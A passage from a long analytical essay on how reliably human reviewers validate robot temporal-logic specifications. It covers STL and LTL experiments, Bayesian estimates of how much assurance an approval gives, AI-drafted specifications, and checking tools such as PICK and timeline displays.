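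After correction for guessing, 90% on questions with four options becomes 0.87. The STL scores, corrected in the same way, were 0.18 in 2023 and 0.30 in 2024, so the easier format doesn't explain this success.

Differences between the tasks probably do explain it. ASQ-IT's users never saw a formula. They used drop-down menus to specify the start of a clip, its end, and one constraint on what happened in between. The researchers chose this design after free-text requests in pilot studies were often too ambiguous, and they judged that the full logic would be too hard to teach laypeople. The menus used terms such as "lane 1" and "behind", whereas the STL specifications gave coordinates and time intervals. Participants could try queries and watch the results while they answered.

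Most importantly, participants only had to understand a query and recognise one clip or sentence that fitted it, not decide whether every clip that satisfied it would be acceptable. This is close to judging a single trace, which the LTL researchers also did well. The results are therefore compatible, because people can learn to read a short temporal statement in ten minutes and still be unable to work out everything it permits.

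Two kinds of mistake accounted for about 90% of the wrong answers from ASQ-IT's users. Some people confused being behind a car with being in front of one. Others misunderstood the constraint on the middle of the clip, usually by ignoring it. In the example question that Amitai and colleagues reproduce, all four answers fit the start and end of the clip, and only the constraint distinguishes them. People who attend mainly to where a plan starts and finishes would also struggle with the corridor, where the robot loses halfway and then arrives on time.

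In a second study, 13 graduate students with some knowledge of AI looked for the event that triggered a fault in the driving agent. In one session that Amitai and colleagues describe, a student had four possible triggers to test, became confident in the third after watching 12 clips that fitted it, and never tested the fourth. Stopping there was sensible because only one trigger on the list was right. A reviewer who validates a specification the same way will stop too early, because a specification may still permit a losing plan after the reviewer has seen twelve that win.

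### Which explanations remain untested?

Both STL papers suggest that practice at breaking rules could help, but nobody has tested this. Siu and colleagues point out that formal methods courses give little practice in checking specifications by hand, beyond very small formulas or single traces. They suspect that experience in auditing, quality assurance or law may be more useful than experience in constructing rules. Hurley and colleagues suggest recruiting lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants. The idea is plausible because it would explain why formal training helped so little, but neither experiment identified people with this kind of experience or compared them with anyone else.

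Researchers could easily separate satisficing from a tendency to answer "yes" by asking whether the robot can lose while obeying the specification, instead of whether the specification guarantees a win. "Yes" would then mean that the specification is faulty, so if people prefer "yes", they would reject more specifications of every kind, including valid ones. If people are satisficing, and stop at the first plan that answers the question, they would look for losing plans and catch more of the faulty specifications without rejecting more of the valid ones.

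Several studies indirectly suggest that having to reason about the map makes specifications harder to judge, but no experiment has varied this difficulty while keeping the formula the same. The corridor example suggests a way to do so. The G[0,5] version is valid, but if the goal moves one cell closer to the start and the condition becomes F[0,10](x ≥ 2), it permits a loss, because a robot that enters −2 at step 6 can now reach the goal in time. If people's accuracy depended on the distance between such cells and not on the wording, the difficulty would come from combining the formula with the map.

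## How much assurance does an expert's approval give?

If a specification has an even chance of being valid, one reviewer's approval raises that chance to about 65%, assuming the reviewer is as accurate as the average participant in the 2024 experiment. If the chance is already 90%, approval raises it to about 94%. A second approval helps less than one might expect, because reviewers probably tend to miss the same faults.

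### Approval as a diagnostic test

A doctor who interprets a positive test result has to know how common the disease is and how often healthy people test positive. The same reasoning applies to approvals. Let p be the probability that a specification is valid before anyone reviews it. Let a be the share of valid specifications that the reviewer approves, and b the share of invalid ones. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

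probability that an approved specification is valid = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The probability that an approved specification is valid equals the probability that a specification is both valid and approved, divided by the probability that it is approved. An approval multiplies the odds that the specification is valid by a/b, where a is the probability that the reviewer approves a valid specification and b is the probability that the reviewer approves an invalid one.

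The figures at the start of this section assume that a = 0.65 and b = 0.35, so an approval multiplies the odds that a specification is valid by 1.86. These rates fit the 2024 results, in which average accuracy was 65% and a specification's true validity had no detectable effect on accuracy. But Hurley and colleagues do not report a and b separately, and few of their participants knew formal methods well.

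| Chance of being valid before review | After approval | After rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 6% |
| 50% | 65% | 35% |
| 90% | 94% | 83% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 98% |

Suppose this reviewer sees 1,000 specifications, of which 900 are valid. The reviewer approves 585 valid ones and 35 faulty ones, so 5.6% of the approved specifications are faulty, compared with 10% before the review. When faults are rare, an approval at these rates leaves a little over half of the original risk. For one approval to raise the chance that a specification is valid from 90% to 99%, the reviewer would need to be 11 times as likely to approve a valid specification as a faulty one, for example by approving 65% of valid specifications and about 6% of faulty ones.

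The same reviewer rejects 380 specifications, 315 of them valid. A team that discarded every rejected specification would lose about a third of its valid ones. A rejection is much more useful if it comes with a losing plan, which software can check against the formula, but reviewers usually have no comparable evidence for an approval.

Equally accurate reviewers can differ in how much assurance their approval gives. The three hypothetical reviewers below are all 65% accurate when half of the specifications are valid.

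| Reviewer | Approves valid ones (a) | Approves faulty ones (b) | 50% rises to | 90% rises to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 50% | 62% | 93.5% |
| Even-handed | 65% | 35% | 65% | 94.4% |
| Strict | 50% | 20% | 71% | 95.7% |

The strict reviewer's approvals give the most assurance, but this reviewer also rejects half of the valid specifications. Participants in the 2023 experiment tended to approve specifications, so they were probably closer to the lenient reviewer, although the scoring makes it hard to tell how close.

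An expert's approval may give somewhat more assurance than the average participant's. If experts were ten percentage points more accurate on both kinds of specification, with a = 0.75 and b = 0.25, their approval would raise the probability that a specification is correct from 50% to 75%, or from 90% to 96%. Nobody knows whether these rates are right, since the 2023 experiment had only 13 participants familiar with formal methods. Individual reviewers also differ widely, and a signature doesn't show how good the reviewer was.

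### Adding a second reviewer

If two reviewers with the original rates judge a specification separately and their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve a valid specification with probability 0.65² = 0.42 and a faulty one with probability 0.35² = 0.12. Approval by both raises an even chance that the specification is valid to about 78%, and a 90% chance to 97%. Approval by all eight of eight such reviewers would raise an even chance to more than 99%, but all eight would approve only about 3% of valid specifications.

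This calculation overstates the assurance if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Let r be the correlation between two reviewers' verdicts among valid specifications, and assume it is the same among faulty ones. Both reviewers then approve a valid specification with probability a² + r·a(1 − a) and a faulty one with probability b² + r·b(1 − b).

| Correlation r | 50% rises to | 90% rises to |
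|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated mistakes) | 78% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 72% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 95% |
| 1 (always the same verdict) | 65% | 94% |

Reviewers' mistakes can be correlated even if the reviewers never talk to each other, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose half of the faulty specifications have an obvious flaw, which a reviewer overlooks 10% of the time, and the other half have a subtle one, like the detour in the corridor, which a reviewer overlooks 60% of the time. The average is still 35%, but two reviewers will both approve 18.5% of the faulty specifications instead of 12%. If a specification has an even chance of being correct, two approvals raise that chance to only 70%.

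The difference grows much larger with more reviewers. If all valid specifications are equally easy to approve, eight approvals now raise the probability that a specification is valid from 50% to 79%, instead of to more than 99%. Almost every faulty specification that eight people approve has a subtle flaw, so each further approval multiplies the odds of validity by only 0.65/0.60, or about 1.08.

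The experiments give some reason to expect people to make mistakes on the same specifications. In 2023, participants were especially likely to miss faults that permitted a loss, and in 2024 only 32% of answers to one question were right. If the specification in that question was faulty, two participants picked at random would both have approved it about 46% of the time. Neither paper reports how often participants' mistakes coincided, although the researchers could calculate this from their data.

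### Approving only when confident

A team might try to make approvals more reliable by accepting only those in which the reviewer feels confident. This works only if reviewers feel confident more often about their correct approvals than about their mistaken ones. If they are confident about a share c of the correct approvals and a share d of the mistaken ones, a confident approval multiplies the odds by

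(a × c) / (b × d)

If c and d are equal, they cancel out, and the approval is worth exactly as much as before.

| Confident about correct approvals | Confident about mistaken approvals | 50% rises to |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 65% |
| 52% | 48% | 67% |
| 80% | 30% | 83% |

The middle row roughly matches what the 2023 data would imply. Siu and colleagues found that confidence was 0.09 standard deviations higher on right answers than on wrong ones. If ratings followed a bell curve and the team accepted only the more confident half of its approvals, it would accept about 52% of the correct ones and 48% of the mistaken ones. This probably overstates the benefit, because the 0.09 comes from each person's average ratings, and single ratings vary more. The team would discard half of its approvals to raise the share that are correct by less than two percentage points.

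The rule would have even less effect with reviewers like the familiar group, whose ratings were so high that nearly all of their approvals would pass.

### Would working engineers do better?

Siu and colleagues do not apply their results directly to people who validate real robots, citing differences in training, stakes and knowledge of how often specifications are valid. They treat the experiment as a starting point for considering what researchers who claim interpretability may have overlooked.

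The game was simple, and an engineer might reason better about a real warehouse than about coordinates on a grid. Hurley and colleagues reply that if people can't validate an intention as simple as winning, they will probably do worse with harder ones. Real settings also don't necessarily make logic easier. According to Siu and colleagues, in the 1990s experiments with the language Z, formulas about real-world things led trained people to fall back on informal rules of thumb. Knowing a warehouse well could help an engineer notice a dangerous route, but it could also lead them to assume the specification includes a rule that it doesn't.

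The task was also new to all the participants. Practice would probably help, since years of experience predicted better interpretation in the Z experiments. But reviewers learn from mistakes only if they find out about them. More than 99% of the plans that satisfy the faulty corridor specification win, so a robot that picked among them at random could run many times before anybody noticed the mistaken approval. Siu and colleagues also doubt that many robot users have experience with formal specifications.

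Each experiment lasted a single session. In the 2024 experiment, people who didn't have to build plans spent about two minutes on each specification, whereas an engineer might spend days. Extra time helps if people use it to look for possible failures, but the time participants spent building plans did not clearly improve their accuracy.

Engineers can also ask colleagues and use software. The participants had no program that searched for losing plans, which is probably the most important difference. But a colleague helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes from the engineer. If a program rules out every losing plan, the assurance comes from the program, and a person's approval adds little unless they have checked something the program couldn't, such as whether it was using the right definition of failure.

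The stakes were also low, since mistakes carried no penalty. Siu and colleagues note that people often react more strongly to losses than to gains. Penalties could therefore make reviewers stricter. The table of imaginary reviewers shows that stricter reviewing can make approvals worth more even if accuracy stays the same. However, an engineer who rejects a specification may miss a deadline, and that pressure encourages leniency.

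Finally, the participants did not know how often the specifications were valid. An engineer usually has some idea, but this knowledge can make their approvals less informative. If 90% of specifications are valid, one that looks faulty to the even-handed reviewer still has an 83% chance of being valid. A reviewer who only wanted to be right as often as possible would therefore approve everything, and the approvals would carry no information. Siu and colleagues add that people tend to rely more on examples they remember than on overall rates, so one recent failure might make a reviewer too suspicious.

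Other differences make the real job harder. Real specifications are longer than the ones in the experiments, and the people who commission a robot rarely state their intentions as clearly as the rules of a game. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* gives the example "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". It has at least two reasonable readings:

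| Reading | Formula |
|---|---|
| Avoid A only when going to C | F[0,10] B ∨ (F[0,10] C ∧ G[0,10] ¬A) |
| Avoid A in every case | F[0,10] (B ∨ C) ∧ G[0,10] ¬A |

The first formula lets the robot pass through A on its way to B. A reviewer who has this reading in mind could understand the formula perfectly, approve it, and still deploy a robot that does what its user wanted to forbid.

Some of these differences could make an engineer's approval give more assurance than the calculations suggest, and others could make it give less, so the experiments can't show which is the case. If an engineer approved 95% of valid specifications and 5% of faulty ones, their approval would give strong assurance, raising the probability that a specification is valid from 50% to 95%. Such engineers may exist, but neither experiment tested for them, and an employer can't identify them by their formal training or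 their confidence.

As of December 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated either experiment. The two studies come from the same laboratory and share an author, Ho Chit Siu, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Hurley and colleagues had not released their raw data or code when they published, but their supplementary material lists every specification they used, so another team could put the same questions to working engineers.

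### AI moves people from writing to approving

Human approval of specifications matters more now because AI models can do much of the other work of verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs, which apply to a mathematical model of the computer, rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions for inputs under 64 megabytes.

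The specifications for these proofs came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project, software converted the tests into specifications automatically, and the proofs ran to about 180 million lines. The method suits checking for crashes because almost everybody agrees that a program shouldn't crash. A robot's task seldom comes with a ready-made test, so someone has to decide what counts as success.

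Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing the specification and modelling the system. They work for a company that carries out verification, so they have an interest in the argument, but it is sound, because a proof guarantees only what its specification requires, however easy it was to produce. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but also warns that verified systems can still have bugs.

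AI models are also drafting the specifications. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they translate engineering requirements into STL. The translation often involves arithmetic, so a reviewer has to check the numbers as well as the logic. For example, "within half an hour" becomes the interval [0,1800] in seconds, 10,000 feet becomes 3,048 metres, and 200 knots becomes 102.89 metres per second.

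Human judges looked at formulas for 100 English and 100 Chinese requirements. They accepted 53% of Claude Opus 4.7's formulas for the English requirements and 49% for the Chinese ones, and no other system did better than 53%. An automatic comparison with reference formulas accepted only 26% and 27% of Opus 4.7's formulas, partly because it can reject a formula that has the right meaning but a different form. People can misjudge formulas too, so the human figures may also contain errors, although comparing a formula with one sentence is easier than working out everything the formula permits.

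This suggests a prior of about 50% for drafts that models wrote in spring 2026, at least on requirements this difficult. The figure is probably higher for newer models, which are stronger, and it varies greatly with the task. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates as high as 99% for translating robot commands into the simpler LTL. The software builds each formula piece by piece and asks the user to choose among the remaining options only when two AI models can't settle on one. In one reported case, its rate of asking for help was 0.378%.

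A correct translation is not always a valid specification, because the original requirement may itself permit failure. Even so, the value of approval depends on the quality of the drafts. If 50% of drafts are valid, about a third of approved specifications would be faulty at the assumed rates, which is far too many for most uses. If 99% are valid, review would reduce the share of faulty specifications from 1% to about 0.5%, but the reviewer would also reject about a third of the good drafts.

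Better drafts could also be harder to review, because a strong model is likely to avoid obvious faults first, leaving the subtle ones that people miss. Suppose 90% of drafts are valid and the reviewer approves 60% of the faulty ones, as in the earlier example with subtle flaws. An approval would then raise the chance that a draft is valid from 90% to only 91%.

People also make mistakes when they write specifications themselves, so these findings don't mean they should go back to writing every one by hand. In the LTL survey, researchers got 28% of the formulas they wrote from English sentences wrong. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) compared human and AI specifications for ordinary programs. Human-written specifications passed the study's validation test for 30.5% of the problems, and the best available AI-written ones passed for 36.0%. The two succeeded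 on largely different problems, so a human author and an AI model might catch some of each other's mistakes.

An imperfect specification can also be useful for finding bugs. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a test on hundreds of real bugs in Java projects, where AI-written conditions on a program's output caught one in eight. Catching some bugs is much easier than guaranteeing that none remain, which is what people usually take a sign-off to mean.

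### High ratings and correct specifications

People often judge AI-written specifications favourably. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), language models turned food-safety regulations into specifications in Gherkin, a format that describes software behaviour in structured English. Participants judged the specification mostly or fully complete in 94% of 120 ratings, and mostly or fully clear in all of them. These percentages measure readers' opinions, and a reader can easily overlook a missing requirement.

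*SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets us compare such opinions with measured quality. Its specifications are for C programs and state what a function needs from its inputs and guarantees about its results. Seventeen graduate students, all trained in the specification language, rated specifications for 14 functions. For each function they saw one version from each of four AI tools and a reference version written by people, without knowing which was which.

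The researchers also used a verifier on a larger set of 50 programs to count how many of the tools' generated statements were correct and how many of the reference statements the generated ones covered.

| Source | Generated statements that were correct | Reference statements covered | Average rating for capturing the program's purpose, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | 67% | 16% | 1.62 |
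| Preguss | 94% | 31% | 2.93 |
| SpecGen | 83% | 60% | 3.92 |
| SpecSyn | 97% | 76% | 4.07 |
| Human-written reference | Not applicable | 100% by definition | 3.95 |

The raters clearly recognised the weakest specifications, but they gave SpecGen nearly the same score as the reference, although SpecGen missed 40% of the reference statements on the larger set. They also rated SpecGen slightly higher than the reference for helping them understand the program (4.05 compared with 3.99, with SpecSyn at 3.78). None of the differences among these three was statistically significant.

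A likely reason is that readers can judge written statements more easily than they can notice what is missing. The faulty corridor specification is hard to judge for the same reason.

The comparison has limits. The 14 functions were ones for which every tool produced a specification, so SpecGen may have covered more of the reference on those than overall. The coverage figures in the table come from versions of the tools that used GPT-5, but Ma and colleagues don't state which model produced the specifications that people rated. Coverage figures for the same 14 functions would have shown much more directly whether the raters overlooked omissions.

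In this study, "correct" also means only that the verifier found that a statement matches what the code does, so a tool could score well by accurately describing a bug. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines this problem by giving models a written requirement and code that may be wrong, and testing which of the two their specifications follow.

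## Which ways of checking a specification work better?

The best-tested alternative to reading a formula is to judge concrete cases on which several candidate formulas disagree. In experiments with other formal languages, people who did this found the right answer more often than people who read a list of candidates, though about a third of their answers were wrong. Nobody appears to have tried the method with STL. The evidence for most other aids is weaker or nonexistent.

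| Way of checking | Evidence from people |
|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting concrete cases | More right answers than reading a list, clearly so on some problems |
| Explanations written by a language model | A classroom study of students reading formulas with and without them |
| Clarification dialogues | Judgements of the questions and the clarified requirements |
| Timeline displays | None so far, though the developers of one tool call for a survey |
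| Automatic search for borderline plans | None |
| Reviewers trained to find exceptions | None |

### How PICK works

Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, present PICK, a tool for people who want an AI model to turn a description into a formal expression. They expect people who must approve a complex expression to wave it through, as many do with security warnings. PICK therefore lets people decide without reading any formula. In LTL, they judge single traces instead:

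1. The user describes the requirement in words, and an AI model writes several candidate formulas, usually about four.
2. Software groups candidates that mean the same thing, then generates traces that some of the remaining candidates allow and others forbid.
3. The user sees two traces side by side and accepts or rejects each one, or marks it "unsure".
4. Each verdict counts as a vote on every candidate.
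5. The process repeats until one candidate with enough support remains, or none does.

| User's verdict | If the candidate allows the trace | If the candidate forbids the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Upvote | Downvote |
| Reject | Downvote | No vote |
| Unsure | No vote | No vote |

Two downvotes eliminate a candidate formula, so one mistake can't remove the right one. In early trials a single downvote eliminated a candidate, and many participants ended up eliminating all of them. A candidate also needs at least one upvote to win, and the main studies required four. Rejecting a trace never adds upvotes, so a formula can't win just by forbidding what the user disliked.

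One problem from the LTL study shows how this works. Whenever the Red light is on, the Blue light must be on then or later. The study used three candidates, in which r means "Red is on", b means "Blue is on" and X means "in the next state":

- A: G(r → F b), the right formula.
- B: r → F b, which has no "always" and so applies only to the first state.
- C: G(X r → (X b ∨ F b)), which ignores Red in the first state and lets Blue come one state too early.

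Four traces would be enough to settle the matter:

| Trace | User's verdict | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red in state 1 only, Blue never | Reject | No vote | No vote | Downvote |
| Red in state 2 only, Blue never | Reject | No vote | Downvote | No vote |
| Blue in state 1 only, Red in state 2 only | Reject | No vote | Downvote, eliminated | Downvote, eliminated |
| Red in state 1 only, Blue in state 2 only | Accept | Upvote | Upvote | Upvote |

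The user rejected a formula that was missing an "always" just by comparing each trace with their own requirement, without knowing what "always" means in LTL.

### Did people choose better with PICK?

Prasad and colleagues recruited people online who had programming experience. They tested PICK on regular expressions (patterns that define what text a program should accept) and access-control policies (rules about who may do what). Each language had three conditions, with 50 participants in each. The control group chose from a list of candidates and could also answer that none was right or that they were unsure. The other two groups used PICK, one with the list on screen and one without it.

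| Problem | List only | PICK with list | PICK without list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression: "b" in every even position | 22% | 60%* | 72%* |
| Expression: 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84%* |
| Expression: calendar dates | 26% | 70%* | 66%* |
| Expression: variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Policy: accounting documents | 40% | 66%* | 70%* |
| Policy: student grades | 46% | 68%* | 66% |
| Policy: computer systems | 46% | 60% | 64% |

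\* Significantly better than the list alone (p < 0.05).

PICK did better in all 14 comparisons, so it probably helps, but its benefit on any particular problem is less certain. After a strict correction for making 14 comparisons, only the four results for even positions and calendar dates remain significant. PICK's eight-point advantage for variable names has a 95% confidence interval from about −11 to +27 points, so the study could have missed a useful gain there.

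The first problem shows why cases can help. The text had to be at least two letters long, use only the letters a and b, and have a "b" in every even position. In the control group, 19 of the 50 people chose an expression that allows only text of even length. The expression looks right until one tries "aba", which meets the description but doesn't match it.

People experienced with the notation made such mistakes too. Thirteen people in the control group said they regularly used or wrote regular expressions, and none of them solved both the even-position problem and the calendar problem correctly.

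The calendar problem was unusual because all four candidates were wrong. To solve it, the control group had to answer that none was right, while PICK users had to eliminate all four. PICK users may have done well here partly because of a general tendency to eliminate every candidate. On the access-control problems, where one candidate was always right, they were two to four times as likely as the control group to end up with no candidate. Prasad and colleagues noticed this pattern afterwards and did not test whether it was significant.

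In a safety check, eliminating every policy is a much better mistake than approving a wrong one, because users who end with nothing know they still have work to do. Suppose 66% of PICK users find the right policy, 17% eliminate every policy and 17% choose a wrong one. About 80% of the chosen policies would then be right, although only 66% of users succeeded.

Seeing the list made no significant difference to PICK users' accuracy. Still, 44 of the 50 people in the regular-expression study's two PICK groups thought the list was or would be useful.

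### Novices and LTL

In the LTL study, fifty people recruited online, whom the researchers did not expect to know LTL, used PICK without seeing any formulas. They worked on three problems about coloured lights, with three, seven and nine candidate formulas. People trained in LTL had written these candidates for the same problems in two earlier studies, including the LTL survey by Greenman and colleagues, so the mistakes among them were ones that trained people make.

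| Group | Task | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with PICK | Judge traces until one candidate remains | 84 of 150 (56.0%) |
| Trained participants, LTL survey | Write the formula | 104 of 240 (43.3%) |
| Trained participants, later study | Write the formula | 59 of 134 (44.0%) |

Prasad and colleagues conclude that novices with PICK were at most ten percentage points worse than trained people, a margin they chose as too small to matter in practice. That is a fair reading of the numbers, but the trained participants had to write a formula from scratch, while the novices chose from a set of candidates that always included the right one. The study therefore doesn't show that novices with PICK would outperform trained people who choose from the same candidates.

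The advantage also came mainly from one problem, in which Red had to be on in exactly one state. This problem suits PICK well, because a single trace in which Red flashes twice exposes the common mistake of allowing several flashes. On the other two problems, the novices did not differ significantly from either trained group.

The novices did far better than chance, but 44% of their answers were wrong, even though they only had to compare short traces with an English sentence. Picking a candidate at random on each problem would give a wrong answer about 80% of the time.

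Small slips could account for many of these errors. Each time a person misjudges a trace, the right formula gets a downvote, and two downvotes eliminate it. On the problem with nine candidates, people who found the right formula typically judged 14 traces. Someone with an independent 5% chance of misjudging each of 14 traces would eliminate the right formula about 15% of the time. With a 10% chance, this rises to about 42%. PICK lets users review and change earlier verdicts, but participants seldom did so. Requiring more downvotes would make losing the right formula less likely, but people would have to judge more traces.

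### What PICK can miss

PICK looks for traces on which its candidates disagree, so it can miss a mistake that every candidate contains. Suppose the user in the lights example also wants Blue to come on within three states but forgets to mention it. All three candidates allow Blue to come on a hundred states later, so PICK could finish without showing a trace where this happens.

The corridor specifications show that the result depends heavily on the candidates. If the candidates include both the G[0,4] and G[0,5] versions, the two disagree only on the twelve losing plans. Any plan PICK could use to separate them therefore enters cell −2, and the user only has to recognise a loss. Two rejections then eliminate the faulty version.

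But suppose the candidates are G[0,3] and G[0,4]. They disagree on 30 plans, all of which enter −2 at step 4. The user rejects two of these plans, which correctly eliminates G[0,3] and leaves only G[0,4]. PICK then keeps showing plans until G[0,4] has enough upvotes. If it picked four of the 2,058 satisfying plans at random, it would include a losing plan only about 2% of the time. Even then, a single rejection would not eliminate G[0,4].

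One remedy is to start with far more candidates. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, do this for LTLf, the version of LTL for finite traces. Their software starts with ten traces the user has judged, builds every formula up to a certain size, as many as 5.1 million, and removes those that conflict with the user's verdicts. When it compared all the remaining formulas, it found each of 36 target formulas after an average of 6.2 further verdicts. When the traces also had to be possible in a given environment, the average fell to 2.5.

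These results come from a simulated user who never misjudges a trace. If a real person misjudged even one, the method would permanently discard the right formula. The method also can't find formulas above the size limit, so it would miss any requirement that needs a longer one.

*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) describes a user study of a related method. Participants showed a robot how to set a dinner table. The robot then set the table in ways that the software could not yet classify as acceptable or unacceptable, and participants judged the results. The learned specifications had an average similarity of 0.86 to the true ones. This suggests that people can give useful verdicts on a robot's behaviour, but it doesn't show that they would do worse by reading the formula.

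### What would have to change for STL?

PICK works with any language in which software can tell whether two formulas are equivalent and can generate cases that one allows and the other forbids. STL meets both conditions on a small grid with a fixed number of steps. Continuous positions and times make formulas much harder to compare, so developers would probably have to fix a time step and a maximum duration.

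The software would also have to account for what the robot can do. The G[0,5] corridor specification and a version with G[0,6] differ as formulas, because a signal could be at −2 at step 6 and at 3 at step 10. No robot that moves one cell per step could produce that signal, so the two versions allow exactly the same plans in the corridor. A tool that ignored the robot's speed would waste the user's time on impossible plans. Roy and Huang's lower number of verdicts in known environments suggests that such limits can also shorten the process.

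Small numerical differences between candidates cause another problem. If one candidate requires the robot to reach 3 metres and another requires 3.01 metres, a person may not be able to see that a plan satisfies one but not the other. The software would need to choose plans that differ visibly, or show the user that the candidates differ by only a centimetre.

STL cases would also be larger. Prasad and colleagues note that traces of two or three states can separate even large LTL formulas, while a plan in the 2024 STL game could last 30 steps. People could probably judge such a plan more easily as an animation than as a list of coordinates. They would also need to see the map, since the same route may win on one map and lose on another. Prasad and colleagues did not apply PICK to SQL, the database query language, partly for a similar reason. A query has a meaningful result only for a particular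 database, so the user has to keep both in mind.

### Explanations from language models

Another approach is to keep the formula and add a description in plain English. Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025) tested this in a classroom in *Augmenting, Not Replacing*. Students learned LTL and then interpreted formulas with and without descriptions from a language model. The researchers used the findings to improve their instructions to the model, then evaluated the new explanations. They do not state in the abstract whether the descriptions made the students more accurate.

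The same group continued this work in *Structured Interactions with LLMs to Support LTL* (Kung, Punuru and colleagues, 2026), which includes a pilot and another classroom study. Students translated LTL formulas into English with help from a language model.

Both projects concern what a formula means, which is only the first step in validating it. A reader with a perfect description of the faulty corridor specification would still have to discover the detour. In the 2023 STL experiment, an English version of each formula did not measurably help.

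A description can also be wrong. If a model gets "until" wrong when it writes a formula, it may well make the same mistake when it explains the formula, and the explanation will then not reveal the error. For this reason, Prasad and colleagues criticise tools that use one AI system to check another.

### Clarification dialogues

Some mistakes arise because the original requirement is unclear. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that asks the user about missing details and ambiguous phrases before it writes an STL formula. In a human evaluation, the system clarified 93.8% of defective requirements, and 93.3% of its questions about vague wording and 94.3% of its questions about ambiguity counted as effective. On two collections of test requirements, its formulas were more accurate than those of the best earlier system.

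These figures show that the questions are usually good, but they don't measure whether people notice when the final formula is wrong. The system's own main example needs such a check. The user begins with this requirement: from 10 to 150 seconds, if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2, signal x₂ will decrease for the next 30 seconds. The system asks how much x₂ should decrease, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user answers that they begin when x₁ first exceeds 0.2. The resulting formula is

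F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

The 30 seconds in this formula begin at time 0. If x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds, the formula restricts x₂ from 0 to 30 seconds, but the user wanted the restriction from 100 to 130. The translation also changed a decrease of 0.5 into a value below 0.5. Both errors arose after the dialogue had established what the user meant. Checking one concrete case, in which x₁ rises at 100 seconds and x₂ rises straight after it, would have revealed the problem.

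*nl2spec* (2023) lets users check a translation piece by piece. It shows which part of the sentence became which part of the formula, so they can correct one part without rewriting the rest. This could help them find a mistranslated phrase, but they still have to judge parts of a formula. It also doesn't help with a fault like the corridor's, which is not in any single part.

### Timelines

A timeline display is meant to show everything a formula allows in one picture. In *What's in a Name?*, Li, Gurushankar and colleagues built ltl2timeline, which draws these timelines for LTL formulas. Each timeline is a row of boxes, each giving the conditions for one moment, with marks for parts that may repeat and parallel rows for alternatives. They prove that the timeline represents exactly the traces that satisfy the formula.

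The tool produced manageable pictures for 85 of the 91 formulas it was tried on, which came from real applications and sets of examples. The pictures make some mistakes obvious. One example is a formula that was supposed to make a condition p alternate between true and false at every step. No trace can satisfy the formula, so its timeline is a single box labelled "start".

The developers did not test whether people understand the pictures, but call for a survey of system engineers. *Linear Temporal Logic and Timeline Visualization* works on designing such a survey. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, suggest combining timelines with model-written explanations so that non-experts can check AI-written formulas. Their research questions concern how accurately and consistently models write the formulas, not how well non-experts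 check them.

For STL, a timeline would need to include numbers, deadlines and the robot's movements. A timeline of the corridor formula alone would show one bar for "stay at −1 or above" up to step 4 and another for "reach 3" up to step 10, which adds little to the formula itself. The loss would appear only if the timeline also showed where the robot can go after step 4.

### Can software find the borderline plans?

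Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could show reviewers edge cases, meaning plans that meet the specification but violate the intention. They propose using robustness, which measures how far a plan is from violating the formula, to generate varied plans that only just satisfy it. A person could then judge whether each plan is acceptable. The idea is sensible because a badly placed limit often lets in unacceptable plans close to that limit.

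In the corridor, however, the overall score doesn't help at all, because all 2,058 satisfying plans score exactly 0.

Scoring the safety condition separately works a little better. Its score is the robot's lowest position from step 0 to step 4, plus 1. All twelve losing plans get the smallest possible score, 0, because the robot is at −1 at step 4. But 796 winning plans in which the robot touches −1 and turns back soon enough also score 0.

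| Plans the software chooses from | Number | Losing plans | Share that lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest overall score | 2,058 | 12 | 0.6% |
| Smallest score on the safety condition | 808 | 12 | 1.5% |
| The same, and reaches cell 3 only at step 10 | 534 | 12 | 2.2% |

If the software showed ten plans at random from the second row, at least one would lose only about 14% of the time.

Variety among the plans shown may matter more than the margin. The lowest cell of a satisfying plan in the corridor can only be 0, −1 or −2. If software showed one plan for each, one of the three would be a loss. But it is hard to know in advance which feature to vary. If the software varied the arrival time instead, it could show a winning plan for every possible time without showing a loss.

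The method also depends on what the specification mentions. If the specification omits a hazard, no part of the score measures the robot's distance from it, so the robot could drive through the hazard and still satisfy every condition by a wide margin.

### When a computer can do the whole comparison

If the intention can itself be written as a formula, as the corridor's winning condition can, people don't have to find a revealing plan by chance. They can use a solver, a program that searches for a solution or proves that none exists, to look for a plan that the robot can carry out and that satisfies the specification but not the winning condition.

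specification ∧ ¬(winning condition)

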